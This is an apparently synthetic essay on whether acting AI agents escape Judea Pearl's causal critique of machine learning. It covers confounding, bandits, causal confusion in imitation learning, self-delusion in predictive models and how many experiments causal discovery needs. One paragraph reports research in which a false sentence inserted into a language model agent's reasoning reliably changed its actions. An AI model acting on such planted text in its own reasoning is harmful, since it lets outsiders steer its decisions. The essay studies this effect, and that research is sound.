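# Do AI systems that act escape the causal critique of machine learning?

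## What is the causal critique, and why might acting answer it?

Machine learning programs improve at a task by fitting themselves to data. For most of the field's history, the data have been records of things that happened without the program's involvement, such as photographs, sales figures, patient files and text. Such records show which things occur together. Philosophers and statisticians have long asked whether they can also show which things cause others. According to the causal critique of machine learning, learning from observed data alone cannot yield knowledge of causes, however much data there is. The critique's best-known proponent is Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Turing Award winner.

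A common reply is that the critique applies to an older kind of system. Many AI systems now act by playing games, running code and calling tools, and they receive the results. Whether this answers the critique depends on what the critique claims.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels. The lowest is association, which concerns how seeing one thing should change our expectation of another. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the example that a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, which a shop can learn from its sales records. The middle level is intervention, which includes questions such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. The records may well include days with a high price, but the price was high on those days for some reason,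 perhaps a shortage, and the same reason may have changed what customers did. The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as what Joe would earn had he finished college, given what he earns without the degree. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional questions, which are mostly about the future, from counterfactual questions, which are about the past.

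Pearl and his colleagues use structural causal models to make these levels precise. Such a model has an equation for each observed variable, which determines the variable's value from its direct causes and from random terms that represent everything left out. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. This removes the arrows into X from the graph.

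Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with Pearl's example of a farmer's sprinkler. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, and both the sprinkler and the rain make the pavement slippery. If the farmer looks up the days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, she gets days from particular seasons, with the rain typical of those seasons. If she turns the sprinkler on for ten minutes herself, the season no longer affects how long it runs, and the rain is whatever it would have been anyway. The two procedures can therefore give different figures for slipperiness. The season is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other.

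Confounding can even reverse a conclusion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary population in which a quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients, and none of the others, develop high blood pressure, for which doctors usually prescribe a certain drug. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the medical records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But 25% of all patients would survive if doctors gave everyone the drug, and 40% would survive if they gave it to no one. The drug lowers survival on average, but it looks good in the records because most of the patients who receive it can tolerate it.

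### One record, three mechanisms

A smaller case, with two variables X and Y that are each either 0 or 1, shows why more data would not help. In a record of unlimited length, X is 1 half of the time. Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 1, and with probability 0.2 when X is 0. The variables are therefore both 1 with probability 0.4, both 0 with probability 0.4, and mismatched in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.1.

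Three different mechanisms can produce records with exactly the same joint probabilities for two binary variables, X and Y. In the first, X causes Y. A coin toss sets X, and Y takes the value of X with probability 0.8 and the opposite value otherwise. In the second, Y causes X in the same way. In the third, neither affects the other, and a hidden coin toss sets X exactly and Y with 80% reliability. The mechanisms give different results only when someone sets one of the variables from outside.

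| Mechanism | P(Y=1) when X is seen to be 1 | P(Y=1) under do(X=1) | P(X=1) under do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If X has no effect on Y, forcing X to 1 leaves Y at its overall rate of 0.5. No statistical method can pick the right row from the record, because the record would be the same for every row.

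The record still narrows the possible answers. Suppose X may affect Y and a hidden factor may affect both. In the record, X is 1 in half of the cases, and Y is 1 in 80% of those. Setting X to 1 changes nothing for them, so they contribute 0.4 to the probability of Y = 1 under do(X = 1). Nobody has seen what Y would be in the other half with X at 1, so that half contributes anything from 0 to 0.5. The probability must therefore lie between 0.4 and 0.9. More data would make the estimates of those endpoints more exact but would not narrow the interval between them.

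Further variables help somewhat, since different causal graphs can imply different independences, and data can test these. Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023), in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*, use the case of smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer. If smoking causes tar and tar causes cancer, with no other connection, then for someone who already knows the amount of tar, smoking carries no further information about cancer. Unfortunately the reversed chain, from cancer to tar to smoking, implies the same independence, and so does a graph in which tar causes both of the others. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and no test of independence can choose between them. (A graph in which smoking and cancer both caused tar would stand out, since smoking and cancer would then be unrelated in the population at large.)

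Markov equivalent graphs can imply very different effects of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two causal chains, X → Y → Z and Z → Y → X, that generate identical data. If chance flips the value at each link in 10% of cases, their formulas give a probability of 0.82 that Z is 1 after someone sets X to 1 in the first chain, and 0.5 in the second.

### Pearl's argument and the theorem behind it

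Pearl's 2018 paper turns this into an argument about machine learning as a whole. A learning system adjusts its parameters to a stream of input. Pearl argues that as long as the system optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, it remains on the level of association. This holds whatever the objective, even if the system's engineers take care to avoid overfitting and therefore see their work as subtler than curve-fitting. The system therefore cannot answer questions about new interventions, such as a ban on cigarettes. Pearl concludes that human-level AI cannot come from "model-blind" learning alone and needs causal models as well as data.

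Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a higher level almost never collapses to a lower one, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. Collapse would mean that every structural causal model that agrees with the true one on all questions at the lower level also agrees with it on all questions at the higher level. If intervention collapsed to association, for example, correlations would be enough to determine every causal effect.

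"Almost always" has a technical meaning here. Bareinboim and colleagues define a uniform measure over the space of models, counting models that agree at all three levels as one. The models with a collapse have measure zero, much as a line drawn in a square has no area, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. Real mechanisms need not come from a smooth distribution, but this objection applies only to the step from interventions to counterfactuals, where there are exceptions such as fully deterministic models. A collapse never happens in the step from observation to intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, obtain the same result in a setting that also allows infinitely many variables.

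The proof for the lower step takes whatever model is true and builds a rival that produces the same data but has different causal effects. If some observed variable affects another, the rival has a single hidden variable that drives all the observed ones, none of which affects any other. If no observed variable affects another, the rival contains an effect that does not show up in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half of the patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two are statistically independent. The treatment may be useless. Or a quarter of all patients may be people who would recover only with the treatment but never choose to take it. The records would be the same in both cases, but in the second, giving everyone the treatment would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

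More data or computing power would not remove this limit. The theorem shows that even a learner with perfect knowledge of the observational distribution cannot determine the interventional one from it.

### What added assumptions can do

However, the theorem describes a learner that assumes almost nothing about the mechanisms. Statisticians doing causal inference get around the barrier by assuming more. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define the subject as requiring assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. Sometimes researchers have no alternative to such assumptions. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of stress in pregnancy, which researchers cannot induce to study its effects on the fetus.

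The drug example shows how an assumption does its work. Suppose an analyst knows that doctors prescribe on the basis of blood pressure and otherwise at random. She can then compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure, and weight each group by its share of the population:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here X is the drug, Y is survival and Z is high blood pressure. Just under 24% of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who are treated survive. Among treated patients without high blood pressure, about 1.6% survive. The weighted sum is 0.25, exactly what an experiment on everyone would have given. The drug's effect is identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely.

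But the analyst's knowledge of how doctors prescribe did not come from the records. Bareinboim and colleagues present another model that fits the same records perfectly but in which the drug has no effect on anyone. Pearl acknowledges that the data can neither refute nor corroborate the simple graph he uses to introduce the formula, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumptions.

A more general assumption, called faithfulness, is that independences in the data reflect missing causal connections rather than influences that happen to cancel. It excludes the hidden treatment effect in the example above. It does not help with the two-variable record, because X and Y are dependent under all three mechanisms. That case would require much stronger conditions, and some are known for other kinds of variable. Ibeling and Icard point out that observational data are enough to learn every model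 if the variables are continuous, the equations are linear, the noise is non-Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes.

So the theorem supports a conditional form of the critique, which philosophers know by Nancy Cartwright's adage, "no causes in, no causes out". A learner with the right assumptions, whether its designers supplied them or it acquired them some other way, could draw correct causal conclusions from passive data.

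### The reply from acting

The other way past the theorem is to change the data. An agent given the two-variable record can set X to 1 a hundred times. If X causes Y, Y will be 1 about eighty times, and otherwise about fifty, a difference too large to be chance. If Y is 1 about fifty times, the agent can set Y to 1 a hundred times and see whether X follows, so two hundred trials are enough to settle a question that no amount of recorded data could.

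Pearl accepts that a system can learn the effects of interventions by acting. In the paper that sets out the critique, he writes that children do this by playfully manipulating their surroundings, and AI planners by exercising the actions available to them. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the interventional level in their table of the hierarchy, one level above ordinary supervised and unsupervised learning. Kaddour and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning is already causal, and their short answer is yes. The same reasoning seems to extend to language model agents, which are language models that repeatedly take actions, such as executing a program, and receive the results.

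I̶t is a good reply as far as it goes, but it bundles together several claims that can fail separately.

One assumption is that an acting system's data are interventional. The doctors in the drug example acted every day, yet the record of their actions is misleading. They prescribed according to blood pressure, which depended on resistance, so the usual causes still influenced treatment. A system trained on someone else's log is in much the same position as a reader of those medical files. Kaddour and colleagues describe this situation in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of past actions and outcomes from an unknown policy (the rule an agent uses to choose its actions) and cannot try anything for itself.

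Another assumption is that such systems learn causes from the interventional data they get. The data make causal knowledge available, but a system may not acquire it. Kaddour and colleagues observe that researchers in reinforcement learning have mostly built algorithms to maximise reward, while researchers in causality have asked what one can identify from a given causal structure. An agent that has found an action that brings reward may never need to learn why it does.

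What agents learn by acting may not be enough to answer the critique. Pearl's complaint was about interventions not encountered before, and an agent's trials cover only the actions it took, under the conditions at the time. Even a complete set of experiments would generally leave counterfactuals unresolved, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

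## When does an agent's action count as an experiment?

An agent that sets X a hundred times can learn what X does, but the doctors in the drug example could prescribe the drug for years without learning what it does. The difference is how they choose their actions, and probability theory gives an exact condition for when an action counts as an intervention.

### The condition

Let h stand for everything on record before the action, a for the action, y for the outcome, and u for anything outside the record that affects the outcome. Someone who looks up past cases with the same history and the same action finds

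P(y | a, h) = Σ_u P(y | a, h, u) P(u | a, h)

Someone who sets the action from outside, in cases with that history, finds

P(y | do(a), h) = Σ_u P(y | a, h, u) P(u | h)

The formulas differ only in the last term. The upper one weights the hidden factor by how common it was among the cases in which the agent chose a, the lower one by how common it was among all cases with history h. If the choice depended only on h, perhaps together with a coin toss, then someone who knows h learns nothing more about u from seeing a. The weights are then equal, and

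P(y | a, h) = P(y | do(a), h)

so the agent's records are as good as an experiment for cases with that history. If the choice also depended on something unrecorded that affects the outcome, the equality can fail, and the record gives no warning.

An agent can satisfy the condition without choosing at random. If it always takes the same action after a given history, the condition holds, but its records contain no data on the other actions. Choosing at random provides that data, and it makes the condition hold even if nobody knows what u is.

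An action must also change its target without changing the other causes of the outcome. Real actions often change other causes too. Suppose a language model agent edits a configuration file and restarts the server, and then an error disappears. If the agent chose on the basis of recorded information, it has good evidence about the combined effect of the edit and the restart, but it has not learned the effect of the edit, because the restart alone might have cleared the error.

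### Records of the agent's own actions

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows how an agent learning from its own past can fail the condition, even though it can store whatever it saw. Agents often plan with a model that predicts the results of actions. Predicting every future image takes a lot of computation, so designers build partial models that leave out most observations. Anything the policy used but the model leaves out is then a confounder for that model.

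In their example, an agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0, so hugging every bear would give 0.25 on average. But the agent can see which bear it has met. Suppose it has hugged 95% of the teddy bears and 5% of the grizzlies. Then 95% of its hugs were with teddy bears, and its hugs earned 0.925 on average. A model that predicts reward from the actions alone will learn 0.925 as the expected reward for hugging.

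The mistake leads to bad decisions. Suppose the agent could stay at home for a reward of 0.6. It should do so, because even perfect behaviour in the forest earns only 0.5 on average. But an agent that plans with the partial model expects nearly 1 from the forest, so it goes there.

Hugging at random would remove the bias, but Rezende and colleagues point out that an agent acting randomly in a complex environment needs an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations. They propose instead recording a quantity that the agent computes between its internal state and its action, and adjusting for it with the same formula that corrected the drug records. This works because engineers control how the agent computes its choices, whereas nobody has such control over a doctor. Confounding in an artificial agent's own records is therefore avoidable, at least in principle, so the reply from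 acting succeeds here.

### Other people's decisions, and the casino

Logs of human decisions rarely meet the condition, because people act on impressions they do not record and may not notice. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a greedy casino that has two slot machines. Players do not realize that their choice of machine depends on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The casino has found this out, and its machines sense both factors and adjust their payouts. The four combinations of these factors are equally common. The table gives the probability of winning, with an asterisk marking the machine the player would naturally choose.

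| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Players who choose for themselves get the figures marked with an asterisk, which average 15%. The law requires a payout of at least 30%, but the casino passes inspection because inspectors pay players to use a machine picked at random. This measures the average of each row, which is exactly 30%.

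A player who notices which machine she is inclined to play, and then plays the other, gets the figures without an asterisk, which average 45%. Someone who knew all about the drink and the lights could do no better, because the figure without an asterisk is the higher one in every column.

Researchers call the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payouts a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines. Standard bandit algorithms choose using only past winnings, so their plays meet the condition and are proper experiments. They correctly estimate that both machines pay 30% on average, which gives no basis for choosing between them. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated 1,000 plays with one such algorithm, Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. Its total regret (how much worse it did than the best possible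 policy) was about 150 wins, because the best policy wins 45% of plays and Thompson sampling wins 30%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise finds that the algorithm's regret grows linearly, so it never learns to do better.

When the algorithm also recorded the player's inclination and learned separate payouts for each inclination, regret fell to about 11. Adding the casino's existing records lowered it to about 1, so most of the improvement came from recording the inclination. The casino's records show only what players win when they follow their inclination, so the algorithm still needs trials to learn the payouts for going against it.

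The same paper uses a second set of payouts to show that a log can make the worse action look better. Players who choose for themselves win 40% of the time on the first machine and 15% on the second, but under random assignment players win 35% of the time on the first and 37.5% on the second.

*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) recasts the casino as a clinic and argues that overruling a patient's or doctor's choice is often impossible or unethical. Where overruling is possible, the idea is useful, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to a general class of policies that take the agent's own intended action into account. It seems most relevant to AI systems that advise people. If a program's inputs are all on record, its intended action adds no information to h. But a doctor's intended prescription reflects things the system cannot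 see, so the system gains information about them by logging what she was about to prescribe before it advises her.

### Imitation and causal confusion

Many robots learn from demonstrations rather than by trial and error. In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, a program learns to predict an expert's action from the expert's situation, and then takes the actions it predicts. During training it is a passive learner, meaning that none of its data come from its own actions.

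de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a program that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and the dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the light predicts braking very well, and the program learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the program's own actions control the light. If it has not yet braked, the light is off, and so it does not brake for the pedestrian. An identical program that cannot see the dashboard drives well.

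The record may contain everything relevant in this case, since the pedestrian is in the picture too. But the light and the reason for braking seldom appear separately in the demonstrations. (A reward signal can leave the same ambiguity if two cues never vary separately in training.) An experimenter could find out whether the light causes the braking by switching it on and watching whether the expert brakes.

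de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the program sees. With this extra information, programs needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed completely. In the game Pong, they predicted unseen demonstrations better than programs without the extra information but scored lower when they played. The paper also cites another group's results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A program that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that did not, but drove only about half as far and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4.

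The programs did worse when they had more information, which suggests that they had picked up the wrong causes. Ordinary overfitting would have produced poor predictions on the unseen demonstrations.

De Haan and colleagues corrected this problem by letting the system act. They trained a single network that could imitate the expert using any chosen subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and favoured those that earned the most total reward. In the two control tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of episodes. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also worked in those tasks, but not in the Atari games. This is good evidence that a little intervention can resolve causal questions that demonstrations leave open. However, the tasks were simple, the researchers had added the misleading input themselves, and the method needs inputs that separate the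 relevant factors from the irrelevant ones.

Later work has looked for solutions that require less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs none, because it assumes from the start that the misleading input is the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies only the state in which a demonstration begins. On two simple control tasks, its method performed nearly as well as a program whose misleading inputs had been removed by hand.

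Robot policies still learn false cues. According to *BPP* (2026), most of the best ones use only the current observation, because adding past observations often makes them worse. But leaving out the past does not remove every false cue. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood beside it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a test in which a real robot pulled books from a shelf. The demonstrations paired each pulling motion mostly with one background colour. Finding the demonstrations responsible for failures and rebalancing the data led to an 84% success rate. *CofactVLA* (2026) reports that large models controlling robots from images and spoken or written instructions often ignore the instruction and instead follow prominent objects or familiar layouts. According to the paper, its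 correction raised success on real robots by 52.3 percentage points in unfamiliar conditions.

### Models that take their own output as evidence

A model can predict an expert perfectly and still go wrong when it acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, which omit what the expert was told. It learns, correctly, that the expert always finds the prize.

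The model now has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random, say box 1. It then predicts with certainty that box 1 contains the prize, because every opened box in its training data did. The correct probability is 1/2. The model has computed P(prize | a), which is 1, when it needed P(prize | do(a)). The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was, but the model's choice is not evidence because it was random. Ortega and his colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

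Such a delusion can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert who plays a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model then plays without being told which arm is best. If it counts its own pull of arm 3 as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, by 6. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so every pull of arm 3 raises the probability the model assigns to arm 3 being the best, even if the pull loses.

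In one of three sample runs, the model stuck to a wrong arm almost from the start and won 5 times in 20. In another, it settled on a different wrong arm. When the model treated its own pulls as interventions, and so learned only from the payouts, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

Language models learn from text whose authors knew more than they wrote. Someone who names the author of a research paper has usually seen the title page, so in human text the name is good evidence of who wrote the paper. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a language model that does not know the author and guesses "Maxwell". When it produces its next words, the input contains a statement that Maxwell is the author, and the model may go on as if this were established. (Video of people has a similar gap, since it seldom shows why they acted.)

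Ortega and his colleagues propose a remedy for training. The model chooses its own action, an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what he would have done in that situation, and the model adjusts its probabilities towards the expert's choice. The model's action then gives no information about what the expert knows. But this requires an expert who can respond to situations the model creates. With a fixed set of demonstrations, the method fails as soon as the model departs from what the expert did. Even a dataset with every possible sequence would not help, because it would still lack the hidden facts behind each sequence, and training would need some assumption about them.

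Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the error because it treats actions as values the agent sets and learns only from what follows them. By the same reasoning, training a language model on the consequences of its own outputs should weaken its tendency to treat guesses as knowledge, though this is an argument rather than an experimental result. Ortega and colleagues add that the delusion hardly matters when observations reveal the hidden facts. For example, an agent that can look up the paper has little need to rely on its guess about the author.

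It is harder to establish how much present systems suffer from this. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added a sentence to an agent's reasoning, claiming that a second look had shown its second-favourite action to be correct. In the 201 cases they analysed, the agent always switched to that action if the probability of the action it eventually took had been below 0.7. It still switched in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. So text in a model's own reasoning can strongly influence what it does. But a false report of a second look would mislead a sensible reader too. A direct test would compare how much weight a model gives to its own unsupported guesses with how much it gives to the same words from someone who knows.

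### The interventional risk gap

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, try to measure what a learner loses when the condition fails. They consider agents that work with linked services, such as payment and shipping, and a model that learns from records to predict what follows each action. If a hidden factor influenced both the recorded actions and their results, they argue, the model will make errors when an agent acts on its predictions, however well it fits the records. Their theorem states that

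R_int ≥ E[(m_int − m_obs)²]

where m_obs is the best prediction from observed data, m_int is the true average outcome when the agent sets the action, and R_int is the expected squared error of m_obs in that case.

The proof splits the error into the random variation of outcomes around their true average and the squared distance between that average and the prediction. This standard step works for any prediction. The right-hand side is zero if the records contain everything that determined the actions, or if the hidden factor affects only how widely the outcomes vary. Song and Cai obtain a positive bound by assuming a linear model in which the hidden factor shifts the average by a given amount. The theorem therefore restates confounding as a prediction error but doesn't show when an agent will face it.

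In the casino example, the gap may tell us little about decisions. For a player assigned to the first machine, the records predict a win rate of 0.15 and the true rate is 0.30, so the bound is 0.0225. The total expected squared error is 0.2325. The other 0.21 comes from the unpredictability of a 30% chance, and even a perfect causal model would not remove it. The error in the records also doesn't affect the choice of machine, because they understate both payouts equally. With the second set of payouts, the records rank the machines wrongly, but the wrong choice lowers a randomly assigned player's chance of winning by only 2.5 percentage points.

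In a simulation by Song and Cai, the squared error of a model trained on observed data rose from 0.043 to 16.309 as they increased the strength of confounding from 0 to 1. The error of a model given the true causal structure stayed near 0.040. This result confirms the formula in a system built to satisfy its assumptions. In another simulation, the difference between the models fell by 48% as the observed data revealed more of the hidden factor, which we would expect from the condition.

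Their results with language model agents do not isolate the gap. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an agent using their full causal method completed 49.6% of tasks, compared with 37.3% for one whose model learned only from observed sequences. But an agent given the true causal structure completed 42.5%, only slightly more than the 41.8% completed by an agent with no such model. In simulated customer service, drawing attention to the current goal raised the success rate of the agent with the true causal structure from 45% to 75% without changing that structure, so much of the benefit may depend on how the agent receives the information.

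## How many experiments does it take to find a causal structure?

An agent whose actions count as experiments still has to choose which variable to set, and some choices reveal much more than others.

### Three graphs

The causal graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z have the same shapes as the three Markov equivalent graphs of smoking, tar and cancer, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. An experimenter could set one variable to random values many times and watch which of the others change with it.

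| Graph | What changes when she sets Y | What changes when she sets X |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Z | Y and Z |
| X ← Y → Z | X and Z | nothing |
| X ← Y ← Z | X | nothing |

Setting Y gives a different result for each graph, so one experiment is enough. Setting X can confirm or exclude the first graph, but it cannot tell the other two apart, because in both the arrow between X and Y points into X, and setting X removes it.

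Expected information gain puts a number on this difference. It is the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about the graph, averaged over the possible results:

EIG(I) = H(G) − E[H(G | result of I)]

I is the intervention, G is the unknown graph, and H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each graph. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. If the three graphs are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Setting Y always identifies the graph, so it gains all 1.58 bits. Setting X identifies the graph one time in three and otherwise leaves two equally likely graphs, with an entropy of one bit. On average, about 0.67 bits remain, so the expected gain is about 0.92 bits.

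The idea comes from a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. *Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) uses it to choose both which variable to intervene on and what value to set it to. The value matters because setting a thermostat to the room's current temperature, for example, would reveal little. The usual procedure, which *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, is greedy. After each result, the experimenter updates the probabilities of the graphs and picks the intervention with the largest expected gain. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (Zemplenyi and Miller, 2021) applies an equivalent rule to a network of signalling proteins.

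Choosing the best next experiment at each step does not always give the shortest series. Hauser and Bühlmann (2012), in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*, give an example with a different greedy rule, which picks the variable that guarantees the most newly directed arrows. The rule took three experiments on a graph where two would have been enough.

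### Bounds on the number of experiments

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, work out how many experiments a larger system needs when each experiment sets at most one variable. They assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, that faithfulness holds, and that the experimenter can set any variable. They also assume perfect data, so an "experiment" means one choice of what to set, repeated as often as it takes to see exactly which variables are independent.

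Under these assumptions, N − 1 experiments are enough for any graph of N variables, where N is greater than two. Setting a variable shows which of its neighbours it affects, and independence tests among the other variables show which of them are directly connected. The last variable needs no experiment of its own, because setting the other variables has already tested each of its connections.

Fewer experiments may not be enough. Suppose variables A and B each affect all the others, and A also affects B. An experimenter who has set every variable except A and B will know that the two are connected, but not which one affects the other. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not improve this worst case.

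The bound is low compared with the textbook method of varying one factor while holding the others constant. For ten genes with three levels of activity each, Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that the textbook method could take 295,245 experiments, while their method needs nine.

Setting many variables at once reduces the number of experiments further. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that log₂ N + 1 experiments, with the logarithm rounded down, are then enough for N variables and sometimes necessary. If N is 64, the variables can be numbered from 0 to 63 in binary, which takes six digits. In the first experiment, the experimenter randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, independently of one another. The second experiment does the same for the second digit, and so on. Any two variables differ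 in some digit, so some experiment sets exactly one of them and reveals the direction of any arrow between them. One round of pure observation shows which pairs are connected, bringing the total to seven experiments, compared with 63 when the experimenter sets one variable at a time.

If each experiment can set at most eight of the 64 variables, the formula in the same paper gives 19 experiments. Eberhardt and colleagues argued that this many could be necessary, but 16 are enough. The variables are numbered from 0 to 63 and written with two digits in base eight. Each experiment sets the eight variables that share a particular digit in a particular place, and eight possible digits in each of two places make 16 experiments. Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya (2022) describe a later construction of this kind in *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*.

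These figures are for the worst graphs, in which every variable is connected to every other. Observation often settles much of the graph beforehand. Hauser and Bühlmann prove that the number of experiments still needed after that is, in the worst case, log₂ ω, rounded up, where ω is the size of the largest group of variables that are all connected to one another by arrows of unknown direction. In a chain, ω is 2, so a single experiment that sets every second variable is enough, however long the chain. In the three-variable example, that experiment sets Y.

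### What a set of experiments leaves open

An agent can rarely run the full series of experiments, so it matters what a partial series can establish. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, extend Markov equivalence to partial series. Two graphs are equivalent for a given set of experiments if repeating those experiments any number of times cannot distinguish the graphs by their independences or by which mechanisms stay the same.

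Their criterion requires the graphs to be Markov equivalent in the ordinary sense. It also requires that, for each experiment, they still have the same connections after all arrows into the variables it sets are removed. An experiment that sets exactly one end of an arrow therefore reveals the arrow's direction. Other directions may follow by elimination. If setting X changes Y in the three-variable example, the arrow between Y and Z must point to Z, because X → Y ← Z would have made X and Z independent in the observational data.

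The criterion assumes that the experimenter leaves each variable alone at least once. If she always sets X and finds that Y does not respond, she cannot tell whether Y affects X or the two are unconnected, because setting X removes any other influence on it. An agent therefore also needs to observe each variable without intervening on it.

Hauser and Bühlmann consider a chain of p variables whose directions are all unknown. Observation leaves p possible graphs, one for each variable that might be the source from which all the arrows lead away. Setting a variable shows whether it is the source and, if not, on which side of it the source lies. With 100 variables, setting the first might leave 99 possibilities, but setting the fiftieth leaves at most 50. An experimenter who sets one variable at a time, halving the range with each choice, needs at most six experiments.

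Someone who already has the right graph in mind can confirm it with one experiment, by setting the supposed source. Choo and colleagues compare checking a graph with finding one. Their search procedure never needs more than a constant multiple of log n times the experiments required to check the true graph on n variables, and on chains no procedure can guarantee a better rate. So a good initial guess can save many experiments, and an agent might get one from text written by people who have already worked out the structure.

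### Noise and sample size

The bounds count experiments but not the trials within each. If every link in the three-variable example copies its cause only 80% of the time, and each variable is equally often 0 and 1, one trial of setting Y yields about 0.13 bits of information instead of 1.58, and one of setting X yields about 0.06. Setting Y is still the better choice, but identifying the graph with confidence takes many trials.

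*Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) calculates how many for systems that work like a chain reaction, where blocking one component always stops everything downstream of it. The danger is that a component that is not downstream happens to stay inactive in every trial, and so looks as if it were. With N components and n trials of blocking each, the probability of any such mistake is at most

N(N − 1) e^(−qn)

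where q is the lowest probability that a component which is not downstream becomes active. For ten components and q = 0.2, 46 trials per component keep the probability of error below 1%. If q is 0.02, it takes 456.

Choosing experiments carefully may not help when each one has few samples. Hauser and Bühlmann simulated thousands of random systems with up to 40 variables. When they assumed perfect data, they found the causal graph faster with chosen experiments than with random ones. In systems of 30 variables with 50 samples per experiment, random choices did as well as optimal ones, and the advantage became noticeable only with thousands of samples. This is probably because a method for choosing experiments relies on the current estimate of the graph, which is often wrong when data are scarce.

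Weak effects make a causal structure harder to find. Faithfulness requires only that real connections produce some dependence in the data, but *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that when data are limited, the dependence must also not be close to zero for discovery to succeed.

### Hidden common causes and feedback

Hidden common causes can affect the bounds because an experiment protects only the variable being set from confounding. The N − 1 result also relies on independence tests among the other variables, and a hidden common cause can make two of those look connected.

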